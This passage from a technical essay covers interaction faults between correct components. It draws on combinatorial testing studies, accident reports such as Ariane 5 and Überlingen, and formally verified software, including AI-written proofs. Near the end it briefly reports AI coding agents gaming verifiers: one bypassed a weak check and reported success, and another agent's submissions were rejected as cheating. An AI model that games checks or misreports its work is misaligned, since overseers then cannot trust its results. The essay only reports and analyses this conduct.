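Tests covering groups of four settings found every failure that the full set did, with about 5 percent as many tests. This is less impressive for the events that had only three settings, because covering groups of three already meant running every test.

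Testing at a higher level can reveal more failures even after one level reveals nothing new. In these results, moving from pairs to groups of three found no new failures, but a tester who stopped there would have missed 45 of the 72. Similarly, no fault in the Apache reports needed exactly five conditions, but 3.6 percent needed six. The 2010 guide suggests trying one more level before stopping when a level reveals nothing, which would have been just enough in both cases.

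### Evidence from configurable software

Options in configurable software are closer to components than settings such as pressure and volume are, because they often switch whole features on or off. The Linux operating system kernel has thousands of these options.

In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues called on researchers to collect evidence about interaction order in real systems. They noted that this task is circular, because finding every interaction in a large system would mean trying every combination of features, which better evidence was supposed to make unnecessary. They also warned that evidence from a mature system is incomplete, because its developers have already dealt with many interactions.

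Their first results came from four systems and covered different kinds of interaction. In Linux, they looked for code that the build includes only under certain combinations of options, some involving more than 30. In the GCC compiler, they used reported faults, few of which were of high order. (They define order as the number of features minus one, so their "order one" is order 2 here.) The Linux result shows that programmers write code for combinations that a covering array of order 6 is not guaranteed to include, but it does not show that faults of order 30 exist.

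The GCC counts came from Garvin and Cohen (2011), who asked in *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited* what should count as an interaction fault. They examined hundreds of faults from two open-source systems. In 28 cases the fault seemed to depend on a combination of features, but only three of these were true interaction faults by their criterion, which is based on the code itself. Suppose a function mishandles an empty list, and only one pair of options ever passes it one. The failure appears only with that pair, but a good test of the function alone would have found it.

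Garvin and Cohen still think varying the configuration is worthwhile, because it made the other 25 faults easier to expose. The distinction may not matter much for finding bugs, but it matters more for estimating how often correct parts fail together, since counts based on symptoms could be several times too high.

Abal, Melo and colleagues (2018) collected bugs that appear only in some configurations of four highly configurable systems, including Linux. They found that variability makes bugs harder to understand and to uncover. They also made simplified versions of the bugs so that other researchers could test their tools on them.

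Two studies from 2026 provide newer counts. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring 1-Minimal Trigger Configurations for Assessing Linux Kernel CVE Triggerability*, started with 66 known Linux vulnerabilities, each with a program that triggers it. In 34 cases the default configuration was enough. For the other 32, they found which extra options the vulnerability needed:

1. A language model reads the public information about the vulnerability and proposes options that might matter, about 15 on average.
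2. The system adds any other options that these depend on.
3. It switches off one option, rebuilds the kernel, starts it and runs the triggering program again.
4. If the same failure still occurs, the option was unnecessary and stays off. The system repeats this until it can't remove any more.

Of the 32 vulnerabilities, 17 needed one extra option, 11 needed two, three needed three, and one needed four. These counts improve on counts of conditions in written reports because Wei and colleagues tested the effect of removing each option. Kuhn and Reilly suspected that many of the settings listed in the Apache reports were irrelevant, but could not check. Wei and colleagues' counts may still understate the order because they leave out everything the default configuration switches on.

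*Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (Paixão, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that identifies which options determine whether the lines changed by a security patch are included in the finished software. The average was 1.84 options for Linux, 3.23 for the video software FFmpeg, and 1.04 for the programming language PHP.

These averages only approximate interaction orders. One FFmpeg file is included in the program if any of 51 options is on, so a patch to that file counts as involving at least 51 options, even though any one of them is enough to include the faulty code. Including the code does not by itself trigger the fault, which may also need particular inputs.

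### Whether low orders are enough

The number of settings needed to trigger a fault can differ from the number of components involved. This is one weakness in the argument that engineers can test all groups of up to six components and stop. In the telephone screening case, two features are at fault, but the failure needs four settings: A's list includes C, B forwards calls to C, B's line is busy, and A dials B. A fault between two components can therefore have order 4 when a tester counts settings, and tests of all pairs of settings might well miss it.

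A fault can also involve more components than conditions. Kuhn and colleagues cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a famous failure of very low order, because it needed only one operating condition, a higher horizontal velocity than the previous model had reached. Someone counting components might list both the software and the new rocket. The NIST figures do not show how many components each fault involved, so they cannot directly support a limit of six components.

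The number of factors a fault involves also depends on how the tester divides up the inputs. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, describes two ways to treat altered images and altered questions. If each altered version is a value of a single factor, covering all pairs means trying every altered image with every altered question. If the type and strength of the alteration are separate factors, covering all pairs takes fewer tests but doesn't guarantee that every such combination is tried.

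A covering array also covers only the values that somebody chose. Suppose a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the programmer wrote "less than 300" instead of "at most 300". This fault needs only one condition, but an array can reveal it only if 300 is one of the values. Ordinary covering arrays also don't account for the order of events, which mattered for the patient who called both a son and 911. NIST has developed arrays for sequences, in which ten tests cover every ordering of any three out of six events. These don't necessarily cover the exact timing that keeps the two copies of "Call ASAP" blocking each other.

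The reports may over-represent simple faults. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledged that people may have found the easier bugs first. If each setting has ten equally likely values, a user meets a particular pair of values about once in a hundred uses, and a particular set of six about once in a million. Faults of order 6 could then be common in the code but nearly absent from the reports. In the medical data, two thirds of the recalls also lacked the information needed for a count. If complicated faults are harder to describe, they would be more common among those recalls.

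Written descriptions can also leave out conditions. Paixão and colleagues compared their results with descriptions in the US National Vulnerability Database and found that only 1.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned even one of the required options. NIST used the same database for its count of denial-of-service vulnerabilities, so some of the 93 percent that seem to need a single condition may also need a configuration option that their descriptions omit.

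An attacker can look for rare combinations that cause a fault. An optimiser, a program that tries many settings in search of a higher score, can also end up at one, particularly if the fault inflates the score. If combinations arise only by chance, a rare fault does little harm because almost nobody meets it.

Kuhn and colleagues tested a network simulator that has 31,457,280 possible configurations. Tests covering all pairs of settings found no configurations that made the network deadlock, but 752 tests covering all groups of four settings found 14. The researchers divide 14 by the total number of configurations and conclude that a deadlock is unlikely to happen by accident, but that the risk is much higher if an attacker is trying to cause one.

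Their calculation assumes that only those 14 configurations are dangerous, which is almost certainly wrong. Random sets of 752 tests found between 10 and 13 deadlocks on average. That would be practically impossible if only 14 of the 31 million configurations deadlocked, and it suggests that more than 1 percent of them do. The argument about attackers doesn't depend on there being only 14.

Most of the known vulnerabilities in the Linux and denial-of-service studies have low orders, even though people search hard for vulnerabilities. This doesn't settle the worry about attackers, because an attacker needs only one way in and will probably take the easiest. As developers fix the simple vulnerabilities, the complicated ones become more worth looking for.

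Defenders of the method concede part of this. NIST, in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, calls tests of all groups of four to six settings "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason" and says they cannot guarantee finding every defect. It argues partly that nobody can test all 17 billion switch settings, and that a conventional test set of the same size as a combinatorial one may leave out many pairs and triples. Several studies, including the one on web page events, also found that the smaller combinatorial sets revealed everything that the exhaustive tests did.

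*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring the share of combinations that a test set leaves out, so that engineers know how much of the system's behaviour they have not observed. NIST recommends checking whether the tests make the program take every branch. If a covering array fails to do this, the tester has probably chosen the wrong values or combined too few parameters at a time.

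The branch check can expose badly chosen values, but passing it is weak evidence that no interactions remain. In the driving simulations by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, even the searches that missed most of the failures had reached every branch.

The defence is persuasive for a company with a limited testing budget, since covering pairs and triples is cheap and finds many faults. It is less helpful to someone who has to show that no harmful combination exists. With 100 components, even a complete set of tests for groups of six may not cover all 16 billion groups of seven, and the failure reports can't rule out a fault in one of those groups.

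## Accident reports and unstated assumptions

Accident investigators can often explain why engineers missed a fault, because they get to read the specifications, test plans and recordings. Counting the conditions behind the fault shows only how complicated it was. The investigators' findings suggest that, in general, sound components fail together because one of them relies on an unstated fact about its surroundings. Nobody writes the fact down because it is true where engineers build the component, but it is false where others later use it.

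The Bellcore researchers listed violated assumptions as one of several categories of telephone feature interaction, and contracts are a way to record assumptions. The thesis goes further in treating unrecorded assumptions as the usual cause of feature interaction.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. Its guidance units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, were almost the same as those on Ariane 4. There were two of them, with identical hardware and software, so that one could replace the other. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

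1. Each unit had a routine for aligning its sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a late pause in the countdown would not force a long realignment. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its engineers kept the routine to match Ariane 4.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number in the routine that depended on this speed became too large for its 16-bit format, which holds nothing above 32,767.
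3. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

The failure came from assuming that the number would stay small while the routine ran, as it had on every Ariane 4 flight. The project partners shared this assumption at several levels of contract, and it was not entirely unstated. Engineers had checked all such conversions and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were also trying to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent.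 But the code gave no reason for the choice, and the Board found that the volume of documents had hidden it from outside reviewers.

The first assumption became fatal because the shutdown rule relied on a second, that errors would be random hardware failures, which a backup can handle. The backup ran the same software, so it was bound to make the same mistake.

The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so testing the unit against that specification would not have exposed the fault. The engineers could have found it by testing the unit by itself on a turntable, with simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight. For that they needed a correct description of where the unit would be used, but not the rest of the rocket. They did simulate complete flights, but with a software model in place of the real units, partly because they considered the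 units fully tested already.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it arrived at Mars. The orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to keep them from spinning too fast. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. One program on the ground calculated the size of each push, and another used the results to estimate the trajectory.

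NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the first program gave its results in pound-seconds, while the second expected newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. Their last planned correction aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. They later calculated that the spacecraft had come within about 57 km, below the 80 km minimum it could survive.

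The main assumption in this accident was written down, though people often cite the accident as a clash of hidden assumptions. The navigators assumed metric units because the interface specification required them. The first program had never complied, and testing it alone against its own specification could have exposed the error. The accident is not a feature interaction by the formal definition, because one component was faulty before anybody combined it with the other.

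The navigators held another assumption that fits the thesis better. They seem to have expected the orbiter to behave like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panel was on one side, so sunlight turned the spacecraft and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Each extra firing added to the trajectory error. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

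Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the thruster files for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use them, they noticed that something was wrong. But the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, so the effect hardly showed in the tracking data. The team also tried to resolve the discrepancy by email instead of reporting it formally. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a NASA official blamed the loss on the failure of the agency's checks to catch the error, rather than on the error itself.

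### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them. If two aircraft both have it, the devices coordinate, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The timeline comes from FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator:

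- **21:34:49** The air traffic controller, who has noticed the conflict late, tells the Tupolev to descend.
- **21:34:56** TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot points this out, and the commander replies that the controller is guiding them down. Both aircraft descend.
- **21:35:03** The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev.
- **21:35:19** The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller is at another screen, dealing with a late arrival.
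- **21:35:32** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard die.

The designers of TCAS had assumed that pilots would follow its instructions even when a controller disagreed. Some documents stated this rule and others contradicted it. The Boeing operator's manual stated it, following clear guidance from the FAA. The Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to obey it over the controller. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, lists the inconsistent rules among the systemic causes.

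Either rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the Boeing. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed roughly 1,100 feet below. Testing TCAS or either crew separately could not have exposed the problem, because the device worked and each crew would have passed a test of its own procedures. To find it, somebody had to compare the two airlines' manuals or ask what would happen if a controller and TCAS disagreed.

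It had already happened in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS told the 747's crew to climb, but they obeyed the controller, while a nearby DC-10 descended as its own TCAS instructed. The crews could see each other and swerved in time, but nine people on the 747 were seriously injured. Japanese investigators urged the international aviation authority to stress that pilots must always follow TCAS, but their recommendations came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

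### Parts that work but do not fit

The same kind of trouble can stop a project before anyone gets hurt. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe their attempt to build Aesop, a platform for software design tools, from existing parts that each worked but did not fit together. *Another motivation*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, lists the parts as a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for calling procedures in other programs, and a system for passing events between tools.

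Garlan and colleagues blame false or conflicting assumptions about each part's surroundings that were built into the part but left implicit. For example, several parts were designed to run the program's main loop, the code that waits for the next event and determines how to respond, but only one part can do that. The University of Mississippi's *Engr 660*, notes for a course that teaches the article, adds that designers often do not acknowledge such assumptions. This makes it hard to fix the problem by asking for better documentation.

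Garlan and colleagues returned to the subject in 2009 with an article subtitled "Why Reuse is Still So Hard", which concluded that software had changed dramatically but mismatch remained an important concern. Their account is good evidence that working parts can be hard to combine, but it comes from one project, and people who combine parts easily have less reason to write about it.

### Counting interaction failures

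Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, looked for such failures in cloud computing, where companies combine many systems maintained by separate teams. They counted a failure only if each system was correct by its own specification and the failure came from a discrepancy between them. They attributed 11 of 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon (20 percent) to such failures. Half of the 11 incidents lasted longer than about 106 minutes.

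In one case, a monitor that Google had taken out of service reported that the company's user-identification system was using no resources. The system that allocates resources treated the zero as the expected load and cut the identification system's allocation. The resulting outage affected YouTube and Gmail.

The 20 percent figure is rough because companies usually publish reports only on their worst incidents, and the reports were often so brief that Tang and colleagues had to use their judgement. To get more detail, they studied 120 failures among seven open-source systems that companies often run together.

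| Where the systems disagreed | Failures | Leading discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 61 | The structure or meaning of stored data (32) |
| Configuration and monitoring | 39 | Settings that one system ignored or overwrote (18) |
| Control, such as scheduling | 20 | Misuse of the other system's interface (13) |

One of the data failures involved Spark, which processes data, and HDFS, which stores it. HDFS gave the size of compressed files as −1, but Spark required every file size to be zero or more, so Spark jobs failed. The developers changed Spark to accept −1. Other programs that read files from HDFS could still fail in the same way.

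Not every discrepancy is an unstated assumption. The thesis fits 34 of the 61 data failures well. In these, one system relied on a wrong assumption about the other's operations, the two followed different unstated conventions, or they interpreted an undefined value differently. The other 27 involved confused data types or operations that one system did not support, and somebody may have documented those types and limits. Tang and colleagues call the Mars Climate Orbiter a "classic" case, although their definition seems to exclude it.

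*Who Watches the Watchers?*, a more recent study by Gu, Tang and colleagues, found similar problems in "operators", programs that manage other software, such as databases, on the cloud platform Kubernetes. Interactions caused 215 of the 412 operator failures it examined, and 91 of those 215 involved an operator and the software it managed. In 58 of the 91, the operator broke one of that software's rules for safe management, which developers often leave undocumented. The developers of one database operator repaired its procedure for switching to a backup copy at least three times, as they learned from successive failures that the copy must be ready, up to date, and in the right role.

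*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, 2025) analysed 121 interaction bugs from ten robotics projects. Some arose between pieces of software, and others between the software and the robot's hardware or physical environment.

Users make assumptions too. Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* describes a cordless telephone that answers a call when somebody lifts it from its cradle. A person who then presses the answer button out of habit cuts the caller off. Bredereke found 12 such mismatches between what a system does and what its user expects, in 8 of the Bellcore benchmark's 22 examples.

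### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can be unsafe even if every component is reliable. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost a few weeks after the report on the Climate Orbiter. Investigators thought that sensors in the lander's legs had most likely sent a brief signal as the legs unfolded, and that the software had treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines in mid-air. The software met its written requirements, which did not mention such signals even though engineers knew that the sensors produced them.

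Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines give instructions on the basis of some picture of the situation, and accidents happen when the picture is wrong or the instructions conflict. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for such cases in four steps. For air traffic, it might go like this:

1. Name the outcomes to prevent, such as two aircraft coming too close together.
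2. Draw a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. The controller and TCAS both instruct the pilots, and the pilots report to the controller by radio.
3. For each instruction, ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. It is dangerous to tell a crew to descend when TCAS is telling them to climb.
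4. Ask how that could happen. The controller learns what TCAS has advised only if a pilot says so and the controller is listening.

This analysis does not require any part to have been broken. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, which addresses step 4. The right questions are easier to identify after an accident.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to a collision avoidance system for cars. FMEA examines how each part of a system could fail. STPA found more software hazards and slightly more hazards from interactions between components, while FMEA found more component failures. Both methods found nearly all the types of hazard. These results show a modest advantage for STPA on a single system and suggest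 using the methods together.

### Hindsight and prediction

Almost any failure fits the thesis about assumptions in hindsight, which is a weakness. When a bolt snaps, for example, one can say that somebody assumed it would hold. The same accident can also support several diagnoses. The Ariane Board blamed errors in the specification and design of the guidance software, while Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, presented the loss as a case study in system engineering. Both accounts are compatible with a false assumption about the flight path, so the accident is only weak evidence for the thesis.

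A stricter definition of "unstated assumption" would include only assumptions that were true in the component's original setting, missing from the documents its users relied on, and specific enough to check in advance. Ariane 5 meets this standard fairly well. The Climate Orbiter's unit error does not, because the specification stated the assumption and the program never satisfied it. Überlingen is somewhere in between, because the problem was too many written rules.

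Defenders of the thesis can reply that its value lies in finding hazards before an accident. Some evidence supports this. Tang and colleagues wrote data through Spark or Hive, a system for managing tables of data, and read it back through various interfaces of both systems. They found 15 discrepancies, and developers had acknowledged nine of them when the study appeared. Gu and colleagues built a tool that makes operators perform management tasks while it injects faults. It found 86 new bugs in six popular operators and revealed 13 undocumented rules.

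These results are impressive, but neither team began by listing assumptions. Both ran the real systems together and watched for trouble, which is a good idea whether or not the thesis is true. A better test of the thesis would give one group of engineers a list of assumptions to check and another group the same amount of time for ordinary testing.

Ariane 5 also shows that finding an assumption may not be enough to prevent a failure. Years earlier, its engineers had identified the variable that caused the failure as a possible risk, but wrongly concluded that it was safe. The Board therefore recommended identifying the implicit assumptions in the flight software and checking them against the limits of the equipment. Engineers have to repeat that check whenever the component moves to a new rocket.

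The thesis is least useful when people openly want different things. A caller who withholds a number and a person who wants to see it both know they are in conflict, so writing down their assumptions would not resolve it. The thesis also helps little with risks that people already know about. On the night of the Überlingen collision, one controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while a colleague rested, and the BFU found that managers had tolerated this practice for years.

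## Failures in formally verified software

Most of the parts in those accidents and outages had passed tests or reviews but had no machine-checked proof. For such a proof, a program called a *verifier* checks every step of the argument that the code meets its specification. The proof still depends on the *trusted computing base*, which is everything the proof assumes is correct: the specification, the verifier, the operating system, and any unproved code that connects the proved part to the outside world.

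### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in the research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to program without mistakes, and the developers had proved theirs correct.

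The researchers read the code and documentation, guessed what might be wrong, and tested each guess. They also built a *fuzzer*, a tool that disturbs a program's surroundings. It duplicated and reordered network packets, cut off writes to disk halfway, and produced false error messages from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. After more than eight months they had 16 bugs:

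| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between proved code and the network or disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeats the condition just tested, so it can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

None of the 16 bugs was a protocol mistake, although the researchers had searched specifically for those. One bug in Verdi came close. A function generated from proved code lists the requests a lagging server has missed, calling itself once for each request. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

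Chapar's interface bugs are the clearest example of a broken assumption. Its protocol needs a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update on top of a newer one. The developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties listed in the proof. The assumption was written down, but nobody had made the interface code satisfy it.

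The tool bugs could have done more damage. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's report, so it missed a second message indicating that the prover had crashed. It would then approve any program. The prover crashed because a 64-bit program had been shipped with 32-bit libraries.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are large products with many more features. But the verified systems had no protocol bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, also had no interface bugs.

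Fonseca and colleagues explain this as a kind of redundancy. A proved component can violate its proved properties only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier has a flaw that lets that mistake through. The interface code has no such protection, but it is only a few hundred lines long in these systems, so testing it thoroughly is realistic. The researchers' test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, though they built it after finding the bugs.

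### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, a standard that protects Wi-Fi networks, had sound security proofs for two of its protocols, but neither proof covered how the protocols interact. A device joining a network first exchanges four messages with it, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key. A separate protocol then uses the key to encrypt traffic. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that by 2005 researchers had proved that the negotiated key stays secret. Others had proved the encryption secure, and for more than a decade nobody found an attack on the handshake other than guessing passwords.

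Vanhoef then showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which undermines the encryption. Both theorems were correct, but the handshake proof was about whether the key is secret, and the encryption proof assumed the key was properly installed. Nobody had modelled when the device installs the key, or whether it might do so twice. Telephone screening failed in much the same way.

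Researchers later built a formal model of the handshake and the encryption together. The attacks work in this model when it has no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret once suitable ones are added.

### CompCert and seL4

Some proved software has done well in testing. The developers of the CompCert compiler proved that its translation of source code into machine code preserves the program's behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. By about 2015, testers had found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers but no case where the proved part of CompCert produced wrong code.

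One reason is that CompCert compiles a program in a chain of steps, each proved to preserve the program's behaviour, so the whole chain preserves it too. A compiler also has a simpler environment than a server. It reads a file and writes a file, so its proof relies on fewer assumptions about networks and disk crashes that could turn out to be wrong.

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps other programs apart, publish a list of everything their proof assumes. The original list included the compiler, the start-up code and the hardware. For some processors the proof now extends to the machine code, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that an exhaustive list lets people check a few small, specific things instead of many thousands of lines.

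Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a person who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs don't cover every configuration. Even a verified kernel keeps programs apart only if the system's designer sets it up to do so.

### Contracts written by AI models

Proofs like these took experts months or years, and AI models are now taking over much of the work. For feature interaction, the first question is whether a model that can verify single functions can also verify a program made of several.

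Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Local Success Does Not Compose* with a benchmark called DafnyCOMP. It contains 300 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program is a chain of two to five functions taken from programming puzzles, in which one function's output is the next one's input. The researchers deleted the functions' contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones that would make the whole program pass the verifier.

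| Model | Verified in one attempt (%) | Verified within eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.67 | 7.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 1.00 |
| The other nine | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.67 |

On two older benchmarks of single functions, the corresponding scores were 58 and 68 percent.

The researchers sorted 900 failures. In 39 percent, a contract was too weak, too strong or otherwise unsuitable for the functions around it. For example, a function that adds up the digits of a number was correct, but its contract didn't guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so the verifier rejected the program. In another 22 percent, the annotations contradicted the code or each other, and in 14 percent, a proof by induction failed. The rest included timeouts and syntax errors.

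Xu and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the models have a fundamental architectural limitation, because the single-function scores come from different tasks. One of the older benchmarks, for instance, removes hints from inside a function but leaves its contract in place, so the drop in scores combines the effect of joining functions with the effect of having to write contracts at all.

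The way the researchers made the benchmark also counts against their conclusion. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the verified programs one fragment at a time, correcting its specifications in up to ten rounds of feedback from the verifier. It succeeded on 564 of 1,200 programs, or 47 percent. In the test, without that feedback, the same model managed 3 percent on a selection of the programs it had already verified. Much of the drop may therefore come from the lack of feedback.

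Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) later published a conference version that added 100 programs whose functions call each other in more varied patterns. The best score on the chains within eight attempts was even lower, at 2 percent.

### Newer results

Models have improved quickly on single programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on DafnyBench, an older benchmark, rose from about 68 to about 89 percent. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), the best model completed 94 percent of proof tasks taken from real systems written in Rust. On tasks whose original proofs needed helper lemmas (smaller results proved along the way), Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 92 to 87 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 71 to 57 percent.

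The strongest evidence on joining functions comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*. Their system gives each function in a C program its own AI agent, which writes that function's contract. An agent doesn't wait for the functions it calls to have contracts. It assumes some, starts work, and negotiates if the assumptions turn out to be wrong. Conflicts take three forms:

- The called function guarantees too little, as in the digit example. The caller's agent asks for a stronger guarantee.
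- The called function requires too much. The caller's agent asks it to drop a requirement.
- The caller requires too little of its own inputs to satisfy the function it calls. It has to require more, and this may cause the same conflict one level up.

The largest test was a 20,000-line program that reads the certificates used to establish identity online. It has 210 functions, with calls nested up to 16 deep. In under six hours, VERDICT proved every goal about run-time errors, such as invalid memory access, and 90.6 percent of the goals from the agents' own contracts. An earlier tool that works strictly upwards from the innermost functions took about 70 hours and proved fewer than 60 percent of each kind of goal.

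Lin and colleagues also disabled the requests that callers send to the functions they call. On two deeply nested parts of the program, the share of contract goals proved fell from 99.7 percent to 81 percent with one model and 84 percent with another. The change made almost no difference on programs with shallow nesting. Contracts between functions are therefore a separate difficulty, but current models can largely handle it if they can revise both sides of a contract.

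The result covers crashes, not whether answers are correct, so a program that accepted a forged certificate could still pass. Some of the proofs about run-time errors may also rely on the unproved contract goals.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set agents the broader task of writing both code and proofs that the code met its specifications. The task covered 43 collections of modules based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 collections within 90 minutes.

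Each collection has about 63 specifications on average. If the agent had failed at random on 12.7 percent of them, it would have completed almost none of the collections. But the failures cluster, because several specifications often depend on the same few facts that the agent never discovered. The 87 percent success rate on individual specifications gives little assurance to a user who needs a whole collection proved.

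Ye and colleagues found that specifications involving several functions or another module were hardly more difficult than the rest. The harder specifications involved repeated calls or definitions that the agent had to work through. In Vero, people had already written the specifications, so the agents did not have to work out what one module should guarantee to another. The DafnyCOMP models most often failed at that step, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

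Formal verification is also spreading to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

### Defects that survive a proof

AI-written proofs fail in some of the same places as the older ones. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents wrote a collection of security software, and the verifier accepted all 49,280 proof obligations. A function that derived keys in transposed form had passed them all. An encoder was correct for only one of the parameter sets it was supposed to support. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

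The code around the proof is still a weak point. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a compression program verified in Lean, a proof checker and programming language. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. According to a passage quoted on jmason.ie, 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the application itself, and both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a false proof that got through at the step where a verified checker reports its result, and remarks that "a verified checker that prints the wrong verdict is unverified". IronFleet's build tool had the same weakness.

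Proof checkers themselves can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, to make a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. According to the newsletter Computer Things, prover bugs are much rarer than other causes of failure in verified code. That is probably right for people trying to write honest proofs, but it is less reassuring when an AI agent is under pressure to get a proof accepted. In Vero, the graders rejected 14 percent of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating.

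### Missing assumptions and ordinary mistakes

Fonseca and colleagues trace all 16 bugs they found to violated assumptions but, as with the accidents, almost any bug fits that description in hindsight. Under a stricter definition, roughly nine depended on a false belief about the software's environment, for example that requests arrive whole, that packets are never lost or repeated, that a disk finishes every write, or that memory is unlimited. Six look like ordinary mistakes, such as deleting an old backup before saving the new one or testing the wrong variable.

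One reported bug, in IronFleet's specification, is disputed. IronFleet's servers ignore duplicate requests, but the specification doesn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues removed the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

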